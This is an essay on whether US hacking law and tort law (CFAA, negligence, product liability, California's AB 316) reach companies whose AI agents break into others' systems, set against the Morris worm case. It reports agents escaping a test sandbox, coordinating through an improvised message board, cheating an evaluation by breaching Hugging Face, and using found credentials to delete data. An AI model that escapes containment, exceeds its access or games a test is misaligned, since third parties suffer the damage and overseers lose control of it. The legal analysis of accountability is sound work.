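A US jury has already convicted a man over a program that ran further than he meant it to. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them, although he had tried to design it not to. The jury found him guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and the Second Circuit appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Since July 2026, lawyers have argued about whether the same law applies to a company whose AI agents break into somebody else's systems.

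### One copy in seven

Morris was in the first year of a doctorate at Cornell and wanted to show how weak computer network security was. His program was a worm, which travels between computers on its own. He meant it to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it, so the worm checked each computer for an existing copy and moved on if it found one.

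Morris then worried that other programmers would protect their computers by making them always report that they had a copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He expected the extra copies to do no harm because people typically shut their computers down every week or two, which would kill the worm. But he underestimated how often the worm would check each computer.

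The check worked as a stopping condition, but the one-in-seven rule overrode it. How much harm the rule could do depended on how often copies checked computers that were already infected, which Morris had only guessed. In a hypothetical example, a copy that runs for a week before a shutdown and checks seven infected computers leaves one new copy, so the total stays level, while one that checks 700 leaves a hundred. A fixed date on which every copy shut itself off would have ended the spread however often the copies checked.

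An attempt to stop the worm by hand also failed. Morris released it from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell, and soon saw that it was spreading much faster than he had expected. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network and the message got through too late. The worm reached universities, military sites and medical research facilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* says it reached about 10% of the machines then on the internet. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. The trial judge sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

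### Intent to enter, not intent to damage

The jury convicted Morris under a law that applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or keeps authorised users out, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" covered the damage as well as the access. If he was right, the prosecution had to prove that he intended to disable the computers, and he plainly did not intend that.

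The judges held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, mainly because Congress had changed the law's wording. The 1984 version had "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986, Congress used the stricter word "intentionally", but only before the access. A House committee had described the new crime as "malicious damage", which gave Morris some support, but the judges gave more weight to the text.

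On this reading, a person who deliberately enters computers they have no right to enter takes the risk of whatever follows, while someone who gets in by accident is not liable. The Senate committee wrote that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. It was discussing a neighbouring offence, obtaining information, but the judges found the same concern behind the provision used against Morris. The passage helped the prosecution in 1991 because it suggested that Congress cared about intent only at the point of entry, but in 2026 it is among the best arguments the AI companies have.

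Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all on the network. The judges disagreed because the worm exploited flaws in other people's software, guessed passwords and spread to computers on which he had no account.

### How the law has changed

Congress later replaced "Federal interest" computers with "protected" computers, which include practically any computer connected to the internet. It also divided the damage offence according to the defendant's state of mind. This division appears in Justia's *1997 US Code* (1997) and remains in the current text on govinfo, the federal government's document site.

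| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional | No separate requirement |
| Sending harmful code, (a)(5)(A) | Access is not required, but the sending must be knowing | Intentional damage |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless |
| Damage with loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | No separate requirement |

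The last offence preserves the rule in *Morris* that a defendant who meant to get in is liable for damage they did not foresee. None of the four offences covers a defendant who intended neither the entry nor the damage.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, people exceed their authorised access if they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not if they look at permitted information for an improper purpose.

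This makes several of the 2026 cases hard to prosecute as hacking. At PocketOS, the agent used the company's own token, which Railway's system accepted for the kind of request the agent made. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went through a form that anyone could fill in. Hugging Face is a much clearer case of access without authorisation, because the agents got past its defences using other people's logins and flaws in its software, much as Morris's worm had done elsewhere. Some of those logins were in a public dataset, but that makes little difference, because finding a login does not give someone permission to use it.

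### Who "accessed" the computers?

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided a civil case about a shopping assistant. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an agent that can find products on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, and sued under the CFAA when they kept visiting Amazon's site. The agent sent pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions, but only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon.

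*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person". The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies. The court therefore held that the user had accessed Amazon and that Perplexity probably had not. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, because it was concerned that Amazon's theory could criminalise people for simply using an agent.

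If this reasoning applies to the July break-in, it was OpenAI that accessed Hugging Face, because it ran the agents on its own systems for its own purposes, with no outside user. Anthropic was in the same position in its tests. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the institute ran the agent, so the institute, not Anthropic, would count as having gained access. The ticket company's developer would count as having accessed the partner's server, even though she was at home and had never seen the password.

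The court limited its ruling to the facts before it. Ropes & Gray suggest that the outcome may be different if an agent connects to somebody else's servers without going through the user's device. Many coding agents run on the provider's machines at a user's request, and it is unclear whether a court would treat the user or the provider as the one who acts. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does to help its users. He thinks a provider that does enough will legally become the one who acts, but nobody yet knows how much is enough.

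### Whose intent counts?

It is harder to find anyone who intended the access, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have wanted an agent to enter a stranger's system. But the agents often wrote down exactly what they were trying to do, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, relied on this in his testimony to a Senate hearing. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Ohm told the senators to take any long report on the OpenAI incident and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession.

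The comparison works because American courts have long held companies criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit, and they treat the employee's intent as the company's. But an employee is a person whose intent the law already recognises. If an agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held, the company is responsible for what it does, as it would be for a robot arm, but the agent has no intent that could be attributed to the company. ZwillGen, another law firm, reads the decision to mean that an agent cannot have the intent the CFAA requires.

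A prosecutor who adopts the tool theory can therefore prove access but not intent. To prove both through the agent, the prosecutor would have to persuade a court to treat it as an employee, which no court has done. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said that any intent an agent had would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

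The Justice Department's charging policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, makes prosecution slightly harder by telling prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI says its staff did not learn that their agents had been inside Hugging Face until about a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. The department can change its charging policy without asking Congress, although Johnson's article treats the knowledge requirement as part of the law.

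The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security research would be of limited use to OpenAI. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer *solely* to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. OpenAI was testing its models, and the agents accessed Hugging Face's systems to cheat on that test, not to help Hugging Face fix anything.

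### Recklessness, knowledge and earlier warnings

Recklessness generally means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. In *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company may be reckless if it turns off a powerful model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the outside world. They think a civil or criminal case for the offence of reckless damage would be plausible.

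Recklessness in this offence applies only to the damage, so the prosecution must still prove that the defendant *intentionally* accessed the computer. Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* and a 2021 civil case against Porsche, in which a software update sent to customers' cars caused damage the company had not intended. But Porsche meant to send the update to those cars, just as Morris meant to send his worm into other people's computers. Neither case shows that a person who is careless about a barrier intends the access a program gains by getting through it.

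Above the Law, a legal news site, doubts that the test was criminally reckless. It compares turning off the safeguards to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, and points out that OpenAI had tried to keep the model contained. The comparison is fair to the original plan but less fair to the restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that an earlier group of agents had broken through part of the barrier, and it should have found out why before restarting.

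Earlier warnings are strong evidence of recklessness because they show what a company knew. California alleges in a civil complaint filed on 16 November that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the complaint also accuses the company of missing or ignoring warnings for six weeks before the attack. OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Even if the number is correct, a court would want to know how many of those incidents involved somebody else's systems. When an agent breaks a rule inside OpenAI's own network, the company learns that its containment may be weak, but it gets less warning that an agent might attack Hugging Face.

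The ExploitGym paper, whose authors included OpenAI employees, was another warning, but it did not predict exactly this behaviour, as the blogger seldo claims in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* The agents in the paper looked for other ways to the flag only inside closed containers. A prosecutor could use the paper to show that OpenAI knew its agents might cheat, but would need the events of May and June to show that it knew they might get out.

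Enough warnings might show that a company knew what its agents could do, but the CFAA requires intent. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, thinks that only the first company to suffer such an incident can claim ignorance, and that any repetition is at least "knowing". The argument is stronger for a company that starts tens of thousands of agents, which should expect even rare behaviour to occur. Still, foreseeing something is not the same as intending it. A firm that builds hundreds of bridges can be almost certain that a worker will die on one of them, yet nobody would call the death intentional. Congress also chose "intentionally" over "knowingly" in 1986 because it feared that the weaker word would cover people who accessed files by accident.

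In 1987 another federal appeal court held, in a case against the Bank of New England, that a company can know what its employees know between them, even if no one employee knows all of it. On that view, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that the team that saw the message board in May never spoke to the people who approved the restart. Other courts have been wary of the idea, and it does not help much to prove intent, because combining what several employees knew does not show that any of them wanted a break-in.

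Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to relax a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because a documented analysis can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. The record can also become the best evidence for the charge if it shows that someone described the danger accurately and went ahead for a poor reason.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer quoted by Tucker, compares the companies, with some hesitation, to a tiger's owner who fails to lock the cage. If the tiger kills someone, the owner might well be guilty of manslaughter, since recklessness can be enough for that crime. The CFAA has no equivalent for computers. Congress could make it a crime to recklessly let a program into someone else's system, but that would also expose students with badly written scripts and users who leave a coding agent running overnight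 to prosecution. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA, and was unsure that amending it would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology.

### Is this the Morris worm again?

On 3 August, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

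The comparison has considerable merit. Morris and OpenAI's staff were skilled people running a security experiment. They started programs that could break into computers, relied on a limit that did not hold, and lost control of them. The court convicted Morris even though he had tried to prevent the damage and then to stop it. If a student who made a faulty estimate deserved a criminal record, it would be odd if a company with thousands of agents and several weeks of warnings did not deserve even an investigation.

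Morris, however, put the worm on the network himself and wanted it to enter strangers' computers. He did not expect it to make so many copies once inside. OpenAI was surprised by the entry itself, which is the one thing the court in *Morris* said a defendant must intend. The decision is therefore more useful to the AI companies than to a prosecutor. Anthropic could rely on it too, since it told the agents in their prompts that they had no internet access, and its staff believed this.

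The criminal law doctrine of transferred intent does not turn OpenAI's plan to have its agents hack one computer into an intent to hack another. Under that doctrine, a man who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer, but the act he intended must itself be a crime. OpenAI's agents were supposed to attack machines that OpenAI had set up for the purpose, and breaking into one's own computer is not a crime. A closer comparison is a shooter at a rifle range whose bullet passes through a rotten wall and hits a neighbour. The shooter may be reckless, especially after the wall has failed once, but did not intend to shoot anyone.

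The answer would change if a company discovered that its agents were inside another firm's network and chose to let them continue. From that moment, a prosecutor would have a case much more like *Morris*.

### A prompt author who means to commit a crime

This difficulty mostly disappears when a person tells an agent to break into a bank and it does. For centuries, courts have treated someone who commits a crime through an innocent agent, such as a child or an employee who knows nothing of the plan, as though they had committed it themselves. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave its nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old child found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, although the poison had reached the baby in a way she had not planned.

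American federal law has a similar rule, under which a person who wilfully causes someone else to do what would be a crime if that person did it directly is punishable as the principal offender. A prosecutor may not need this rule when the act is done by an AI agent. If the agent is a tool, the user who aims it at the bank has accessed the bank's computers directly, just as a burglar who uses a crowbar has broken in himself. *R v Michael* suggests that it should not matter whether the agent finds its own way in, so long as the user wanted it to get in.

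Under the innocent-agent rule, the prosecution must still prove the same intent. OpenAI's carelessness therefore does not count as a plan to enter Hugging Face, and the rule cannot be used to convict the ticket company's developer, who wanted forty passing tests. A harder case is a user who asks an agent to get money quickly, expects it to steal and is careful not to say so. The law treats this person like any other thief, but the prosecution has to prove what the user meant. It might be helped by earlier prompts, a deleted instruction not to break the law, or a log showing that the user watched the theft happen and typed "keep going".

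The companies that make the tools are even further from criminal liability. Just Security, a legal journal, explains that aiding a crime requires deliberate participation, so knowing that a customer might misuse a product is not enough. Conspiracy requires an agreement to break the law. Two people who plan a hack with an agent's help can conspire with each other, but a user presumably cannot conspire with the agent, because it is a tool.

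### What prosecutors and the FBI have done

Cohen and colleagues report that an executive order of 2 June 2026, issued before any of this became public, directed the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally, including by "employing AI agents". That wording fits a person who prompts an agent to commit a crime well. An executive order cannot widen a criminal statute, so whether it fits a company that has lost control of a test depends on the same question of intent.

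Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to seldo. The FBI declined to comment when the press asked about it in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

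Hawley also questioned the FBI's director, Kash Patel, at a hearing that month. Patel called such attacks "the new frontier" and said the bureau needed to pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes, but should not punish those who "created something lawfully" if a criminal then took it and changed it. OpenAI fits neither description, because it did not build its models for crime and no criminal took them. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, has said only that the Justice Department will investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one.

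By early December 2026, no federal prosecutor had announced charges or a criminal investigation over any of the year's agent intrusions. This is only weak evidence that no investigation exists, since the FBI often keeps its inquiries secret. But former officials such as Bailey and Raj have given legal reasons for restraint, and those reasons would apply to Anthropic, Google and Meta as much as to OpenAI.

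State prosecutors have been willing to open criminal investigations into AI companies on other grounds. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Sued by Florida AG Over Alleged Exploitation of ChatGPT Users* mentions one in Florida, over ChatGPT's alleged part in a mass shooting at a university in 2025. A person committed that crime, so prosecutors do not have to show that a machine intended to kill. In the Hugging Face case, states have used civil powers instead. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, in what press reports describe as a consumer-protection inquiry. California's suit seeks an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. California probably will not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to get in to win its public nuisance claim.

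## Civil claims in the United States: foreseeability, intervening causes and AB 316

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. Civil liability usually depends less than criminal liability on what a defendant intended and more on whether it was careful, so a civil claim often avoids the main obstacle to a prosecution. But LASST's suit is an awkward first test, because LASST is not the victim and the law it relies on still requires knowledge.

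### The suit against OpenAI

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing that access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses the company of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant".

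The hacking law lets the owner of the computer or data sue. LASST owned neither, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets anyone who has lost money or property challenge a business practice that breaks another law. LASST's claimed loss is the time of its staff, who "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association suing the insurer Aetna, but only for work that served the association's existing mission and was separate from the lawsuit. LASST exists largely to bring legal cases about technology, so it may find it harder to show that the work was separate from its lawsuit.

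Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST asks for an injunction. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that part of the injunction would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. If a court granted only that part, the order might not forbid a repeat of what happened in July, since OpenAI says its staff did not know where the agents were.

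To meet the knowledge requirement, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Courts generally find wilful blindness when a defendant thinks a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. The restart on 7 July fits this test fairly well for another escape from the sandbox, but less well for a break-in at a particular company, which nobody at OpenAI is known to have suspected.

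OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. No ruling had been reported by early December.

Hugging Face has a much better claim but has not brought it. It owns the computers, so it could sue directly under the hacking law and recover the cost of checking its systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' traces (records of what they did) and to commit $100 million worth of computing power, so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in July. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told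 WIRED that there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face had not acted.

In a negligence claim against OpenAI, it would not matter much whether a machine escaped by itself or an engineer misconfigured a sandbox, because failing to contain an agent known to look for ways out is careless either way. The Next Web suggests that what OpenAI owes depends on this distinction, which may be true of a moral appeal for $100 million.

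### Duty, and the trouble with lost data

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is the usual starting point for analyzing a negligence claim, though it does not bind courts and California's rules differ in places.

Under the Restatement, someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. A user who sets an agent running creates a risk, and so do the companies that build the harness and train the model. The victim does not need a contract with any of them. New York's highest court established this for manufacturers in 1916, when it let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel on a car bought from a dealer.

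A defendant has a stronger argument that it owed no duty when the danger comes from someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI wants a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have learned of the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. In July's break-in, OpenAI was running the agents itself, and no outside criminal was involved.

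The word "physical" poses the more serious difficulty. It covers damage to tangible property, but courts disagree about whether electronic records are tangible. If they are not, the ticket company's partner has suffered only a financial loss, and courts rarely let strangers recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule against businesses that had lost customers during a months-long gas leak near Los Angeles. The car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion would face the same objection if they sued Cursor or Anthropic. This long-standing rule could be a bigger obstacle for many victims of agents than any new issue that AI raises.

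### Breach

Whether a defendant was careless depends mainly on how likely the harm was, how bad it would be and how hard it would have been to prevent. Suppose an overnight run like the ticket company's has a one in 2,000 chance of doing $100,000 of damage to an outsider, an expected loss of $50. Telling the agent to stop and report if it is blocked takes a minute. If that removes four-fifths of the risk, it cuts the expected loss by $40. Watching the agent all night would cost several hundred dollars in wages to avoid an expected loss of $50. On these invented figures, the developer was careless to leave out the instruction, but not to leave the agent unattended overnight.

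A harness designer can protect every user by building in an exit by default. Over a million such runs, an exit with the same effect would save $40 million. If it also made agents abandon 1% of good runs, at $30 each, the lost work would cost $300,000, so the designer would need a very good reason to leave the exit out.

Whether a model developer breached its duty of care depends on what its tests had shown and what training could have done about it. A plaintiff would look for evidence like Anthropic's decision to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without impossible tasks, because the company already had the alternative and rejected it partly for convenience.

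OpenAI could respond as it did to California's suit, by saying that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not carrying working radios that would have warned of a storm, although few of its competitors supplied them. The judges thought a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a precaution.

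### Factual cause when odds are all there is

The plaintiff must also show a more than 50% chance that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. Replays of an agent's run are unusually good evidence for this. Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system in about 69% of Anthropic's replays and in none when a note from the operator forbade it. The company it attacked could use those figures to show that the missing prohibition was a cause.

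Causation is harder to prove when a precaution would have reduced the risk only slightly. Suppose better training would have cut the chance of harm from 10% to 8%. It would have prevented two of every ten harmful runs, so in any one case the harm would probably have happened anyway. If all the victims sued separately, every one of them could lose, even though better training would have spared a fifth of them. Courts have faced this problem in cases about toxic chemicals, where many ask for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk. Anthropic thought its two versions of Mythos 5 would do similar things at slightly different rates. If that is right, it could win on causation even if a court found its choice between them careless. A plaintiff might do better to challenge the decision to release the model without a clearer warning.

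The rule is easier on plaintiffs when there were more causes than were needed to produce the harm. If two careless people each light a fire, and either fire alone would have burned down the house, the Restatement treats both as causes. It does the same when causes are sufficient only in combination. In its example, three people lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and the force of any two would be enough to push it over. The Restatement treats each person as a cause, even though the car would have gone over without that person.

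This prevents the prompt author and the harness designer from both escaping liability by blaming each other when either an insistent prompt or the lack of a way to exit would have been enough to keep a compliant model going.

### The risk standard and the model's choice

Under the Restatement, a careless person is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. The standard illustration is an adult who gives a child a loaded gun. If the child drops it and breaks a toe, the adult is not liable for the broken toe, because the danger of handing over a loaded gun is that somebody gets shot. Similarly, if the ticket company's developer left her agent running all night and the laptop's old battery started a fire, the missing scope in her prompt would not make her liable for the fire, because fire is not one of the risks that make such an omission careless.

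In a negligence case, California has the better argument about whether the July attack was foreseeable. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that the company knew how dangerous its models were, yet ran the tests in a setting that had flaws and did not supervise them properly. OpenAI can describe the attack as hundreds of agents organising themselves through an improvised message board, which surprised even people who study such things. But courts generally ask whether the *type* of harm was among the risks, and do not require the defendant to have foreseen its extent or the exact way it came about. Here the agents got into somebody else's computers, which is not a surprising type of harm from agents that had already broken out once.

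The defendant's last argument is that the agent's own decision came between the carelessness and the damage. The Restatement applies its risk standard to intervening acts too. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a contractor had put up a flimsy barrier around a roadworks excavation in New York. A driver who had forgotten his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed through it, and boiling enamel burned a worker. The contractor blamed the driver, but the court upheld the contractor's liability because the risk of cars coming through was the reason a proper barrier was needed.

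By the same reasoning, a model's choice to leave its scope should not break the chain of causation when the precaution was meant to guard against that choice. A company that puts agents in a sandbox because they may try to get out cannot then treat such an attempt as an outside event. If the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in the Perplexity case, nobody has intervened. Even if it is more like a person, its act was still one of the risks the company was guarding against.

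The model's choice helps a defendant more when the defendant had no reason to expect it, which is most plausibly true of the person who wrote the prompt. If a hobbyist asks an agent for a tidier spreadsheet and it emails threats to a supplier, the hobbyist was probably not careless in the first place, so would not be liable even if the chain of causation were unbroken.

Later human choices are more likely to break the chain of causation. If someone downloads an openly available model, retrains it to ignore restrictions and uses it to attack a hospital, the original developer can point to a deliberate crime that it may have had little reason to expect. A harness designer has a much weaker argument when a user switches off approvals, because the designer built that option and advertised its effect. AISI's test falls between these cases. The institute made a deliberate, informed choice to remove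 the developers' filters, but a developer that allows expert testers to do this can expect them to do it.

The ticket company's partner would have a different fight with each defendant:

| Step | Prompt author | Harness designer | Model developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | She started the run, and her employer would normally answer for her | It built a product that acts on other people's systems | It trained a model to be used in such products |
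| Breach | She set no scope and gave no instruction for a blocked task | It provided no default limit or exit | It knew from testing that the model misused passwords, if it did |
| Factual cause | Would the agent have obeyed a prohibition? | Would it have used the exit before finding the password? | Would feasible training have at least halved the risk? |
| Scope of liability | Should an ordinary user know that agents do this? | It has bug reports, so it can hardly deny knowing | It has test results, so the same applies |
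| Intervening act to blame | The model's choice | The user's decision to turn off approvals | The choices of both the others |

### When the model is a component

A negligence claim concerns the defendant's conduct, while a product liability claim concerns whether a product was defective. Under strict product liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. In practice plaintiffs plead both negligence and product liability. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains strict liability counts for defective design and failure to warn, and negligence counts on the same two grounds.

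Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. An agent that deletes a database seems an easier case than a chatbot, because a defendant is unlikely to argue that the deletion was speech.

A model inside another company's harness resembles a component, such as a valve in a boiler. Under the product liability volume of the Restatement, a component's supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the final product defective. A company that supplies a sound valve is therefore not liable merely because the boiler is defective.

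In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic supplied the model and Cursor built the agent. Anthropic could argue that a general-purpose model is a component with no defect, and that Cursor was free to add its own controls. A plaintiff could answer that the model is defective because it readily uses any credential it finds. A design defect claim usually requires a reasonable alternative design. A later Claude model with a lower rate of destructive behaviour is some evidence of one, but the plaintiff would have to show that the alternative was feasible when Anthropic sold the earlier model. The integration rule could become more important as developers publish detailed advice on harnesses and train their models to work in particular ones.

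Product liability would be of little help to Hugging Face, because it applies to those who sell or distribute products, and nearly all the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. Some activities, such as blasting, carry strict liability because they remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care and few people engage in them. Hugging Face could argue that testing uncontained hacking agents is such an activity. OpenAI would reply that the test was supposed to be contained and that reasonable care would have made it safe, but that reply could support a negligence claim against it.

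### Sharing out the damages

If several parties are liable, a jury assigns each a percentage of the responsibility. Under the Restatement, the jury should consider each party's conduct, including their awareness of the risk or indifference to it, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. This is much looser than a formal measure such as the Shapley value, but it takes account of what each party knew about the risk.

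Suppose the partner lost $200,000, and a jury puts 10% of the fault on the partner for leaving an old password active, 30% on the ticket company, 20% on the harness designer and 40% on the model developer. The partner's own 10% share reduces the award to $180,000. For financial losses, California lets the partner collect the whole award from any one defendant, who can then seek the others' shares from them. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the partner would be $40,000 short if the harness designer were a bankrupt start-up. The rule matters a good deal when a small firm has built the harness that runs a large company's model in a loop.

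Juries divide fault among people and organisations, so they can't assign a percentage of it to the agent. In Carro and Lagnado's survey, participants saw the AI as more of a cause than a user who had asked only for money. Jurors who think like that will have to assign the AI's share to someone else, possibly the developer.

### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that today's AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so rules that depend on intention could excuse harm whenever someone uses a program to do the work. They propose that the law instead judge AI by objective standards, such as whether its behaviour was reasonable, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible for reducing the risks. In some areas, the law could ascribe an intention to the program,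 for example by presuming that it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

This suits negligence, which already applies an objective standard. It also avoids a long argument about whether OpenAI's agents really meant what they wrote. But several things remain unclear.

A rule that people must not gain by using AI in place of a human gives different answers depending on which human a court compares the AI to. Employers are usually liable for harm caused by careless employees, but much less often for harm caused by independent contractors. The ticket company would probably have to pay if an employee had used the stray password, but it might not if a freelance programmer had done so.

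The proposal also gives little guidance on how to divide responsibility among the agent's prompt author, harness designer and model developer. Ascribing intention to an agent is risky outside civil law. If courts presumed that an agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts and then attributed that intention to its owner, they could convict a company of a deliberate crime when it had only been careless.

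Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, draw instead on medieval English animal law. They sort AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held responsible for them (Farrar 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). They compare a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian and a hospital's triage system to a pit bull, since both have owners who pay for the harm. A freely copied model that gives bad coding advice is like a fox, which people mostly tolerate, and a dangerous system outside anyone's control is like a wolf.

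Farrar offers the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez is right about this case, because OpenAI still owned the agents even though it had lost control of them for a while.

### What AB 316 rules out

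California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The three verbs cover nearly everyone involved in an agent's run. The model developer developed the AI, the prompt author and the operator used it, and a harness designer who turns a model into an agent has at least modified it and probably developed a new system. The verbs do not cover a company like Railway, which only received the agent's request. Railway could still argue in a California court that PocketOS's agent acted on its own, but the argument would help it little, because its 48-hour delay was meant to allow unwanted deletions to be undone.

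AB 316 creates no new right to sue, and the plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim. The defendant keeps its other defences and can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations. In the ticket company's case, the developer could still argue that the agent would have ignored any instruction, that no ordinary user would have expected it to use a stray password, or that the partner should have disabled the account.

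Under AB 316, a defendant cannot argue that the agent decided to act by itself, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do this. The two can be hard to tell apart, and a good lawyer can recast the first as the second. Where the agent's choice was foreseeable, the barred defence would usually have failed under the risk standard even without the statute. The statute probably matters most earlier in a case, because it removes an argument that might have persuaded a judge to dismiss the case or confused a jury. It may also encourage the human parties to blame one another, since they can no longer blame the machine.

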